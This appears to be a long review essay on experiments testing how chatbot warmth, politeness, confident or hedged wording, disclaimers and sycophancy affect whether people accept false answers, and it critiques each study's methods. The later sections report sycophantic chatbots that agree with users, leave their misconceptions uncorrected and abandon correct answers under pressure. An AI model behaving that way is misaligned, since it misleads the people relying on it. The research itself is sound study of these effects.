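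| False answers accepted, out of 9 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |
| Trust in the chatbot, out of 10 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

Students with the polite chatbot accepted on average one and a half fewer false answers than those with the neutral one. This difference was highly significant, but the difference for right answers was not significant. Politeness therefore seems to have made students better at telling right answers from false ones. Pak and colleagues call the improvement modest. The neutral group scored 0.79 and the polite group 0.80 on their measure of this ability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the group averages reproduce these scores only if the accepted answers of each kind are counted as a share of all 30 questions. The measure requires the share of right answers accepted and the share of false answers accepted. Calculated that way, the scores are roughly 0.64 for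 the neutral group and 0.73 for the polite group. Both groups would then have been much worse at spotting errors than the published scores suggest, and politeness would have helped more.

But the students' extra caution may have had little to do with politeness. Pak and colleagues produced the polite versions by asking a chatbot to rephrase each answer with politeness markers, and in their published example this changed more than the tone. The question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The neutral false answer says outright that the designer was an invented Italian immigrant named Giancarlo Fabbroni. The polite version has Fabbroni "secretly formulate" the owner's visions, never says plainly that he designed the building, and ends by saying his role "warrants polite further inquiry". The polite version of the true answer still says clearly that Julia Morgan designed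 it.

If the other rewritten answers were similar, only the false ones had become vaguer and more doubtful, which alone could explain why students rejected more of them. The polite versions were also somewhat longer and, in this example, more awkward to read. Students who received them rated the quiz more mentally demanding (4.7 compared with 3.8). Pak and colleagues take this as a sign that politeness made students pay more attention, but stilted prose can also have that effect. They also raise the possibility that students were simply surprised by a polite machine.

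Unlike "Amazing question!", polite phrases such as "with respect" also signal deference and distance more than friendly intent, so this experiment does not directly contradict the one with the warm chatbot. Another difference is that the students learned after every question whether they had answered correctly, and could soon work out that the chatbot was often wrong. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, an adviser's confidence stopped making a significant difference once participants got such feedback for free. Feedback may weaken the influence of other cues too.

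Earlier research on machine manners, which Pak and colleagues review, also gave mixed results. In a 2004 flight-simulator study by Parasuraman and Miller, people trusted a polite but unreliable system about as much as a rude but reliable one, and performed about as well with it. That comparison does not show how much politeness helped and how much rudeness hurt. In 2023, Guyton and two of the researchers behind the quiz experiment found that people using more advanced automation, such as a system that recommends a decision, performed better when the system was less polite. They suggested that an impolite system might lower people's confidence in their own ability and so make them rely on it more. Pak and colleagues therefore expected a polite chatbot to mislead fewer people.

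*The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 study by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth did not increase people's acceptance of chatbots, although it made them see less risk. The study measured acceptance of the technology, however, and someone can be happy to use a chatbot without believing a particular answer from it.

### Checking the answer

A friendly tone matters less if people check what they read. Liao and Sundar therefore divided participants into four groups. One group saw only the assistant's answer. A second also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Before continuing, a third group had to click a verification button that let them find out whether evidence supported the answer. A fourth group could click such a button or ignore it.

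McVerry reports that trust fell only among participants who clicked a button, which nearly half of those who had the choice did. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Sundar calls verification "a useful antidote" to the persuasiveness of conversation.

The evidence from the optional button is weaker than it sounds, because people who distrust an answer are presumably more likely to check it. Suppose half of all users would rate an answer 3 for credibility and the other half 5, and only the first half click. The clickers would average 3 and a group without a button would average 4, even if clicking changed nobody's mind. The mandatory button avoids this problem because trusting users have to click too. If the average rating in that whole group is lower than in the group without a button, the check itself must have had an effect.

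A mandatory check could do more harm than good if it makes people doubt everything an assistant says and the assistant is usually right. The experiment could not detect this harm because its assistant never gave a true answer, so greater scepticism was always an improvement. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with true answers and test whether the check reduces people's trust in them.

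Participants in the experiment with the warm chatbot had more freedom to check its answers, and the researchers used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to catch its errors. The sample may be unusual because most people who began the survey left after learning that they had to install the extension.

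Warmth had no significant effect on whether people asked the chatbot more questions, consulted another AI source or visited an ordinary website, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. If warmth has no effect on checking, it differs from confidence, since Sah and colleagues' participants paid for feedback less often when the adviser was confident. The researchers who tested warmth suggest that it matters after people have checked, when the chatbot and a website disagree and the person has to pick one. They did not record what participants read on each site, so they could not test this directly.

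People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate than others. This doesn't show that searching the web is useless, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict. They used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, and took the other wrong options from misleading results too. For example, bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in 2001 and Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became more famous and many websites say that elephants were first. A participant who checked the chatbot's claim that elephants were first could easily find a page that agreed with it. By contrast, a search for how long garlic oil keeps would be much more likely to turn up a warning about botulism.

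One question, which asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, has a debatable answer. The researchers counted 2009 as correct, when France did so, and had the chatbot answer 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. They concede that 2000 is correct if the question is about the first country to declare it a human right. Participants were least accurate on this question, and some who agreed with the chatbot may have had good reasons.

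Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, and the researchers propose it as an alternative way to verify answers. Their own breakdown gives this advice less support. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore reflect the kind of person who consults several chatbots, not the effect of consulting them. A second chatbot can also make the same mistake as the first, particularly if both draw on the same websites.

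Participants who were more familiar with AI terms did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that they were better at judging the sources they found.

### Ratings, intentions and choices

These experiments measure different things, which makes their results hard to combine. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how consumers respond to chatbot errors and find that researchers often conflate scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means suspecting that an answer is wrong or needs checking, verification means consulting another source, and reliance means using the answer to make a decision. The same person can do all three. Someone might doubt a chatbot's claim that garlic oil keeps for a month, find a blog that agrees with it, and leave the jar on the counter.

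Liao and Sundar measured credibility and counted clicks on the verification button. Credibility ratings are the easiest of these outcomes for a friendly tone to affect, because people may rate a pleasant assistant highly without thinking much about whether its answer is true. This halo effect would raise ratings even among people who would never treat cancer with ginger.

In the quiz experiment, students trusted the polite and neutral chatbots about equally and rated the expertise and quality of their answers similarly, but they accepted fewer of the polite chatbot's false answers. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have concluded that politeness made no difference.

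*The Decision to Verify* reports that Takayanagi and colleagues showed in 2025 that people trusted a language-model financial adviser more when it had an extroverted manner, even though its guidance was objectively worse. This greater trust does not establish that people would invest more money on the adviser's advice. The study also differs from an experiment that holds the answers fixed, because the quality of the guidance changed along with the personality.

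Some researchers ask people what they intend to do. One example, *Does empathetic artificial intelligence influence users' intention to accept health misinformation?* (*Journal of Information Science*, May 2026), concerns chatbots that express empathy in health consultations. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) described situations to older Chinese adults, rather than having them use a live chatbot, and asked whether they would check the chatbot's answer. Intentions are closer to behaviour than ratings of trust are, but saying that one would check an answer takes no effort. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, where checking took a single click, about half of the participants who could skip checking did so.

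Choices on a quiz are the best of these measures because they show which answer a person settled on. They still differ from decisions in daily life, which don't come with four listed options or a search button beside the chatbot. Quiz participants also have little reason to care whether they are right about elephants, so a cheerful tone might be enough to decide their answer. A person choosing a cancer treatment has good reason to look further, but may also be frightened and more receptive to kindness. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made the most additional errors with sad users. An experiment could test whether sad or worried users are also the most likely to believe those errors by giving them the same false answer in a warm and a plain tone and recording what they then chose.

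## Experiments on how confident the wording sounds

A chat model gives each possible answer a probability, but users normally see only the wording, and they judge how likely the answer is to be right by how certain it sounds. The model's probability, the confidence its wording expresses and the reader's estimate can all differ. For example, a model asked how long a food keeps might give "a month" a probability of 46% but write "It will definitely keep for a month", and a reader might then be 95% sure of the answer.

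*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that measure the calibration gap, which is the difference between a model's confidence and the reader's. The paper illustrates the gap with an exam question that a model gets wrong.

### What readers infer from an explanation

The team showed 122 people questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the team measured internal probability as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

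To measure calibration, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a reader gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 18 of them are right. The reader gives another 10 answers a 50% chance, and 5 of them are right. The reader's confidence is 30 percentage points too high for the first group and correct for the second, so the calibration error across all 40 answers is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.225. The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that a reader has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Discrimination is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when it is perfect.

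| | Model's internal probability | Readers, ordinary wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

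For GPT-3.5 with ordinary wording, the calibration gap is 0.264 − 0.104 = 0.160. Readers' estimates were about 16 percentage points further from the model's real accuracy than its internal probabilities were, mostly because readers overestimated how often it was right.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover all levels of internal probability about evenly, which made the set harder. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the selected questions but 63% of the full set, so readers who knew roughly how accurate it usually is would have looked overconfident by 8 points. The discrimination scores are better evidence because expecting too much of the model overall doesn't by itself lower them. Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the internal probabilities separated them fairly well. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable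 about a topic did no better at this than the others.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the explanations sound more confident than the internal probabilities warrant, but tested neither. Raters may have preferred convincing explanations during preference training, or a model that has already committed to an answer may continue with text that fits it, which will usually be an argument for that answer.

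### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and to write answers of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The third and shortest version had about nine words and gave no reason, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

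Readers' estimates closely followed the wording. They also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version). A developer could therefore remove "definitely" from every reply and still leave users overconfident if the replies gave several paragraphs of reasons.

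The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the ratings of answers that had unsure wording at a probability up to 0.65, somewhat sure wording between 0.65 and 0.75, and sure wording above 0.75. The last column of the table gives the results. GPT-3.5's calibration gap shrank from 0.160 to 0.046, and readers of GPT-4o's answers ended up better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities.

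The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure it. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 0.203, so the gap narrowed by a little over a third instead of nearly three quarters. No participant used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its probabilities. Each saw sure and unsure wording randomly mixed, which might have taught them to ignore it.

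Matched wording did not help participants choose better answers. On the exam questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help someone who must pick another and doesn't know which. Doubt is more useful to the person with the garlic oil, because being unsure about the storage time is enough reason to put the jar in the fridge.

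### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment on hedges. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. Two of these groups saw hedges in half of the answers, one in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The third saw no hedges.

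Participants who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly than those who saw no hedges. Their acceptance of wrong answers must have fallen more than their acceptance of right ones. The system was right half the time and each question had only two possible answers, so general suspicion that reduced both equally would not have changed accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attributed the improvement to less overreliance, although some remained.

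The researchers placed the hedges without regard to whether the system was right, so the hedges could not have shown participants which answers were wrong. Presumably a hedge prompted some people to read the linked sources or search elsewhere, and they used what they found to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, hedges can help even when a model cannot detect its own errors, provided users can check the answers.

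Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That alone does not show that first-person hedges work better, but there is a plausible reason they might. "I'm not sure" can only refer to the system itself, while a reader could take "There is uncertainty" to mean that doctors disagree and that the system might still be giving the best available answer.

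### Plain statements, greetings and earlier answers

Most chatbot answers contain neither "definitely" nor "I'm not sure", so it matters how users read a plain statement. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes a game in which people saw questions about obscure capital cities and only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, then chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident ("I'm certain it's") or plain ("The answer is"), and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. Readers therefore seem to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

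This result means that an answer with no stated doubt is as misleading as one that explicitly claims certainty. The nine models tested in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, produced expressions of certainty or doubt in at most about 5% of answers unless the prompt called for them. When the prompt did call for them, 53% of the answers expressing certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those expressing doubt. The wording was slightly informative, but far too unreliable to justify relying on nine out of ten confident answers.

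In further versions of the game, participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the agent had been right. When confident wording always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. For a second group, the agent worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. This group chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the wording was perfectly reliable by then. A third group, whose agent hedged five right answers at the start, chose correctly less often at first (66%) but recovered fully (98%). Early overconfidence thus seems to do more lasting damage than early hedging. Each group began with only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

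Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, used a similar game to show that people can interpret the same phrase differently depending on which agent uses it. Fifty people played with one agent that otherwise sounded certain and another that otherwise sounded doubtful. They relied on moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" about 5 percentage points more often when the doubtful agent used them. A developer therefore can't assign a fixed meaning to each phrase, because users will interpret it in light of everything else the chatbot has told them.

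People also relied on moderately confident phrases more often for questions in college mathematics (58.5% of the time) than in law (49.6%). This fits the positive machine heuristic, the tendency to expect machines to be precise, although language models are not especially accurate at arithmetic.

The same researchers also tested two agents that were identical except that one opened half its replies with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" Unlike most experiments on warmth, this one kept the claims and the expressed confidence the same. Greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect on warmth and raised reliance by 2.9%.

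The abstract gives a more dramatic figure, that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. That figure compares participants who formed different impressions of the same greeting agent. It does not show that the greeting caused the reliance, because people inclined to rely on the agent may also have been inclined to rate it highly. In this game, replacing a hedge with a confident phrase changed reliance by tens of percentage points, while adding a friendly greeting hardly changed it.

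### Explanations that help until they are wrong

The agents in these games gave no reasons. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues for its answer. Participants judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people wrote them to fool others. ChatGPT's explanations, based on Wikipedia passages, gave the right verdict on 78% of claims. The table shows participants' accuracy by what they saw and whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation for the claim was right.

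| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Many said they trusted the explanation because it was convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. A more fluent model would contradict itself less often, so its remaining errors could be harder to spot.

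Even so, the explanations helped on average, raising accuracy by 26 points when right and lowering it by 14 when wrong. If those figures stayed the same, explanations would beat no help as long as they were right more than 35% of the time. To beat the Wikipedia passages, they would have to be right about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was slightly above that, and overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages.

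Presenting arguments for both sides works somewhat like a hedge, since the reader no longer gets a single verdict. It raised accuracy by 21 points where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 where it was right. On these figures, the two-sided version improves overall accuracy only if the ordinary explanation is right less than 60% of the time. When ChatGPT could not argue convincingly for one side, it occasionally exposed the weak case by giving the same verdict in both arguments, and readers took that as a reason to believe the verdict.

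These results come from 16 people per condition and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so the break-even points are rough. The experiment shows that a reasoned argument can mislead people about a false claim. It did not vary how confident the explanations sounded, so other experiments are needed to measure how much of this effect is due to tone.

### Disclaimers

A developer can display a general disclaimer to warn users without changing any answers. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a disclaimer modelled on ChatGPT's, which warned that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Each of 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. For a question about the colour of the sun from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor hallucination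 pale violet and the major one neon green. About half the participants saw the warning beside every answer.

| Type of answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers without significantly affecting those of genuine answers, so it made people better at telling them apart, but the effect was small. Minor hallucinations still scored above the middle of the scale. The warning led people to dislike answers more often but did not significantly change how often they liked or shared them.

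The false answers may also have been unusually easy to question. Minor hallucinations included words like "surprisingly", and major ones included phrases like "closely guarded secret". A warning can prompt readers to notice such signs, but a calmly worded error, such as one about garlic oil, has none. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), which also used genuine answers and minor and major hallucinations, participants were least confident in their judgements of the minor ones, so readers most need help with subtle errors.

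Researchers in Germany tested a disclaimer in 2023 and found no significant effect. They showed 508 people a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, after telling some of them that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The experiment had a 92% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so a substantial effect is unlikely. But everything in the chat was true, so the result doesn't show whether a disclaimer would protect people from a false answer. It is compatible with the findings of Nahar and colleagues, whose warning also didn't lower ratings of true answers.

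A disclaimer beside every answer cannot show which ones are wrong. At best, it makes readers look harder for mistakes, and they may stop noticing it after a few days. The small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not make people more sceptical. A hedge on a particular answer can direct readers to the answers most in need of checking, if the model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones.

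*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) gives an example of a specific warning that worked. People used an AI search tool to compare cars, and the tool gave a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it had confused the measurements with the seats up and down. Few people questioned the figure in ordinary text, but they were more likely to ask a follow-up question when the tool coloured it to show low confidence.

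### What hedging costs

A model that hedges its doubtful answers will also hedge some right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues. On realistic factual questions, scores mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, a model that is wrong 25% of the time must withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Most frontier models rarely refuse to answer, so their error rates stay higher.

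The simulation concerns withheld answers, but it can also be used to estimate what would happen if the model hedged them instead. Of 100 answers, the model would give 38 plainly, 36 of them right, and hedge 62, 39 of them right. Suppose users accept 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, about as they did in the capital-cities game. Compared with giving every answer plainly, hedging would reduce the wrong answers they accept from 22.5 to about 4, but also reduce the right answers they accept from 67.5 to about 36. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what users do when they don't accept an answer. If they look it up, as Kim and colleagues' participants could, they mainly lose time. If they go with their own guess, they could end up with more false beliefs than before.

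A hedge that only lowers acceptance is therefore too crude for most questions. Because 39 of the 62 hedged answers are right, users should still treat each one as about 63% likely to be correct. Wording such as "probably, but check before you rely on it" might convey this better than "I'm not sure", although readers vary widely in how they interpret moderate phrases.

Users may also prefer a chatbot that doesn't hedge. After playing with both agents in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 74% of participants were willing to play another round with the confident one and only 39.8% with the doubtful one. They also rated the doubtful agent less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35. They may have disliked how rarely it helped them score rather than its honesty, since players scored points only by relying on a right answer and the agent mostly expressed doubt. Chatbot users have a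 similar reason to be dissatisfied if they ask a question and still have to look up the answer. If their ratings reflect this and the developer trains on them, reward models' existing bias against hedging will become stronger.

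## Experiments with chatbots that agree with the user

In most experiments on tone and confidence, the researchers chose the false answer in advance, whereas a sycophantic chatbot takes its answer from the user. It may do harm just by leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected. The results therefore depend on whether researchers compare its users with people who talked to a different chatbot or with people who talked to none. This choice accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between studies of sycophancy.

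The garlic question has a right answer, so an experiment can test whether the chatbot's agreement led the user to a wrong one. If a user asks whether it was fair to leave a friend off a guest list, an experiment can usually show only that the agreement made the user more certain.

### Misconceptions in a technical task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each program trained a model to sort cases into two groups, such as high and low earners, and contained four planted mistakes. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic for one program and gave it no such instruction for the other. In both cases, a hidden model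 that had the solutions identified the student's mistaken beliefs for the chatbot.

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% improvement was not significantly different from zero. Students asked both chatbots similar proportions of misguided questions and relied on both about equally, but they spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the ordinary one.

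The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The ordinary chatbot made their mistaken beliefs significantly more accurate, while the sycophantic one left them about as mistaken as before, so it did harm mostly by failing to correct them.

Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting. They rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's poor advice, thinking they had asked bad questions.

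The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of an ordinary chatbot, which wouldn't have a hidden model to identify the user's mistakes. It also had no group that worked alone, so it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help.

The researchers asked students to state their theories first because, in pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved alike when given open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". This suggests that users can take the simple precaution of leaving out their own view, for example by asking how long garlic oil keeps without saying what they think. But users don't always accept corrections. One student rejected an accurate correction from the ordinary chatbot and then gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

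### Personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on quarrels. In one, 804 people imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where readers judge who is in the wrong. The forum had judged against each poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either justify or condemn their actions.

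The table shows how much higher or lower participants' average ratings were with the sycophantic chatbot, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. They had more trust in both its competence and its morality. Participants described the sycophantic and critical chatbots as "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

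The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, but the other chatbot was instructed to treat those actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a neutral chatbot or a group that talked to no chatbot, the experiment can't show how much of the one-point difference came from agreement making people more certain and how much from condemnation making them less certain. The ratings have the same problem, since people may dislike a chatbot that condemns them.

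The forum's verdict provides at least a rough standard for who was wrong in the imagined conflicts. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. However, Cheng and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which is a fault in advice about a conflict no matter who was right.

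### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas to compare a critical chatbot with an ordinary one. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona was to affirm the user before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona was never to say the user was wrong. The baseline had no persona instructions. The researchers tested all four on standard benchmarks, then had 200 people discuss opinions with them and 198 use them for feedback on emails.

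| | Objective | Baseline | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on neutral questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Sided with both parties to the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions in which the user's confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
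| Gain in email quality, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The first row comes from MMLU-Pro and the second from a version of TruthfulQA in which a simulated user keeps arguing for an incorrect or alternative answer. The personas had nearly the same general knowledge, so the differences under pressure reflect how readily they abandoned correct answers. The 8.7% accuracy mostly shows that the model obeyed an extreme instruction. The baseline's 59.6% is more troubling, because it had not been told to give in and the objective instructions kept the same model's accuracy 22 points higher. Gentler pressure had a much smaller effect. When the user merely questioned a correct answer, the share of answers that changed to wrong ones ranged from 4.2% for the objective persona to 15.4% for the hard-sycophantic one.

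In the opinion study, participants discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. They were also less satisfied with it than with any of the others, and trusted it about half a point less than the baseline after statistical adjustment. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these ratings.

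The personas did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but they did differ in the direction of change. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona moved people an average of about a third of a point towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion. It may also have made them less confident. The odds of a drop in confidence were about five times as high as with the baseline, but the overall difference between the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The statements have no right answers, so neither result shows that anyone's judgement got better or worse.

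In the writing study, participants drafted a complaint about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, then revised both after feedback. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but final quality did not differ significantly. A difference of some practical importance is still possible, because the 95% interval for the objective persona compared with the baseline runs from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better, and the average gain from all the feedback was only 0.30. Almost two thirds of participants considered their English advanced, and a language model did the grading, so better feedback may have had little room to raise the scores.

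Naveed and Fain describe their main result as a gap between accuracy and approval, but they measured the two in different tasks. No participant in the user studies chose between a right answer and a flattering wrong one. The personas also differed in tone, since the objective one was told to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic ones were told to be warm. Participants may have disliked the objective persona's bluntness more than its disagreement.

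### Political opinions and everyday choices

Two papers summarize a 2025 experiment on political conversations by Rathje and colleagues differently. Naveed and Fain report that sycophantic conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarized issues, while models made explicitly sycophantic or critical sometimes shifted them. Both summaries can be true if the effect depends on making a model more sycophantic than usual. A person can also become more certain of a political opinion without accepting a false statement.

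Unlike the other experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's compared decisions made with a chatbot to decisions made without one. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

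Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced this difference by 0.22 standard deviations. The reduction was significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, while polarization increased significantly in only one. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted an increase. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

Yet this chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered participants and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the information in its advice outweighed the slant. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user has thought of three reasons for a choice and none against. The chatbot lists eight reasons for it, including those three, and five against. The list is slanted, but if every reason counts equally, the share of the user's known reasons that favour the choice has fallen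 from 100% to 62%.

The extra sycophancy made the reduction in polarization smaller, but even the more sycophantic chatbot did not polarize choices significantly compared with no chatbot. This is good evidence against the claim that any agreeable chatbot will push people further in the direction they already favour. The evidence applies less clearly to quarrels, where people have more pride at stake and the chatbot can't easily supply facts that the user has left out.

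Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that told people they were wrong. Together with the four-persona study, the results suggest that users dislike a critical chatbot but gain little from one that agrees more than current models do. If so, training on users' approval would discourage developers from making models more critical, but would not necessarily reward more agreement.

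### Flattery and agreement separately

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement independently. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adapted its opinion to the participant's or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the participant or stayed neutral in tone. The table shows participants' ratings of the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

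| | Adapted to the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

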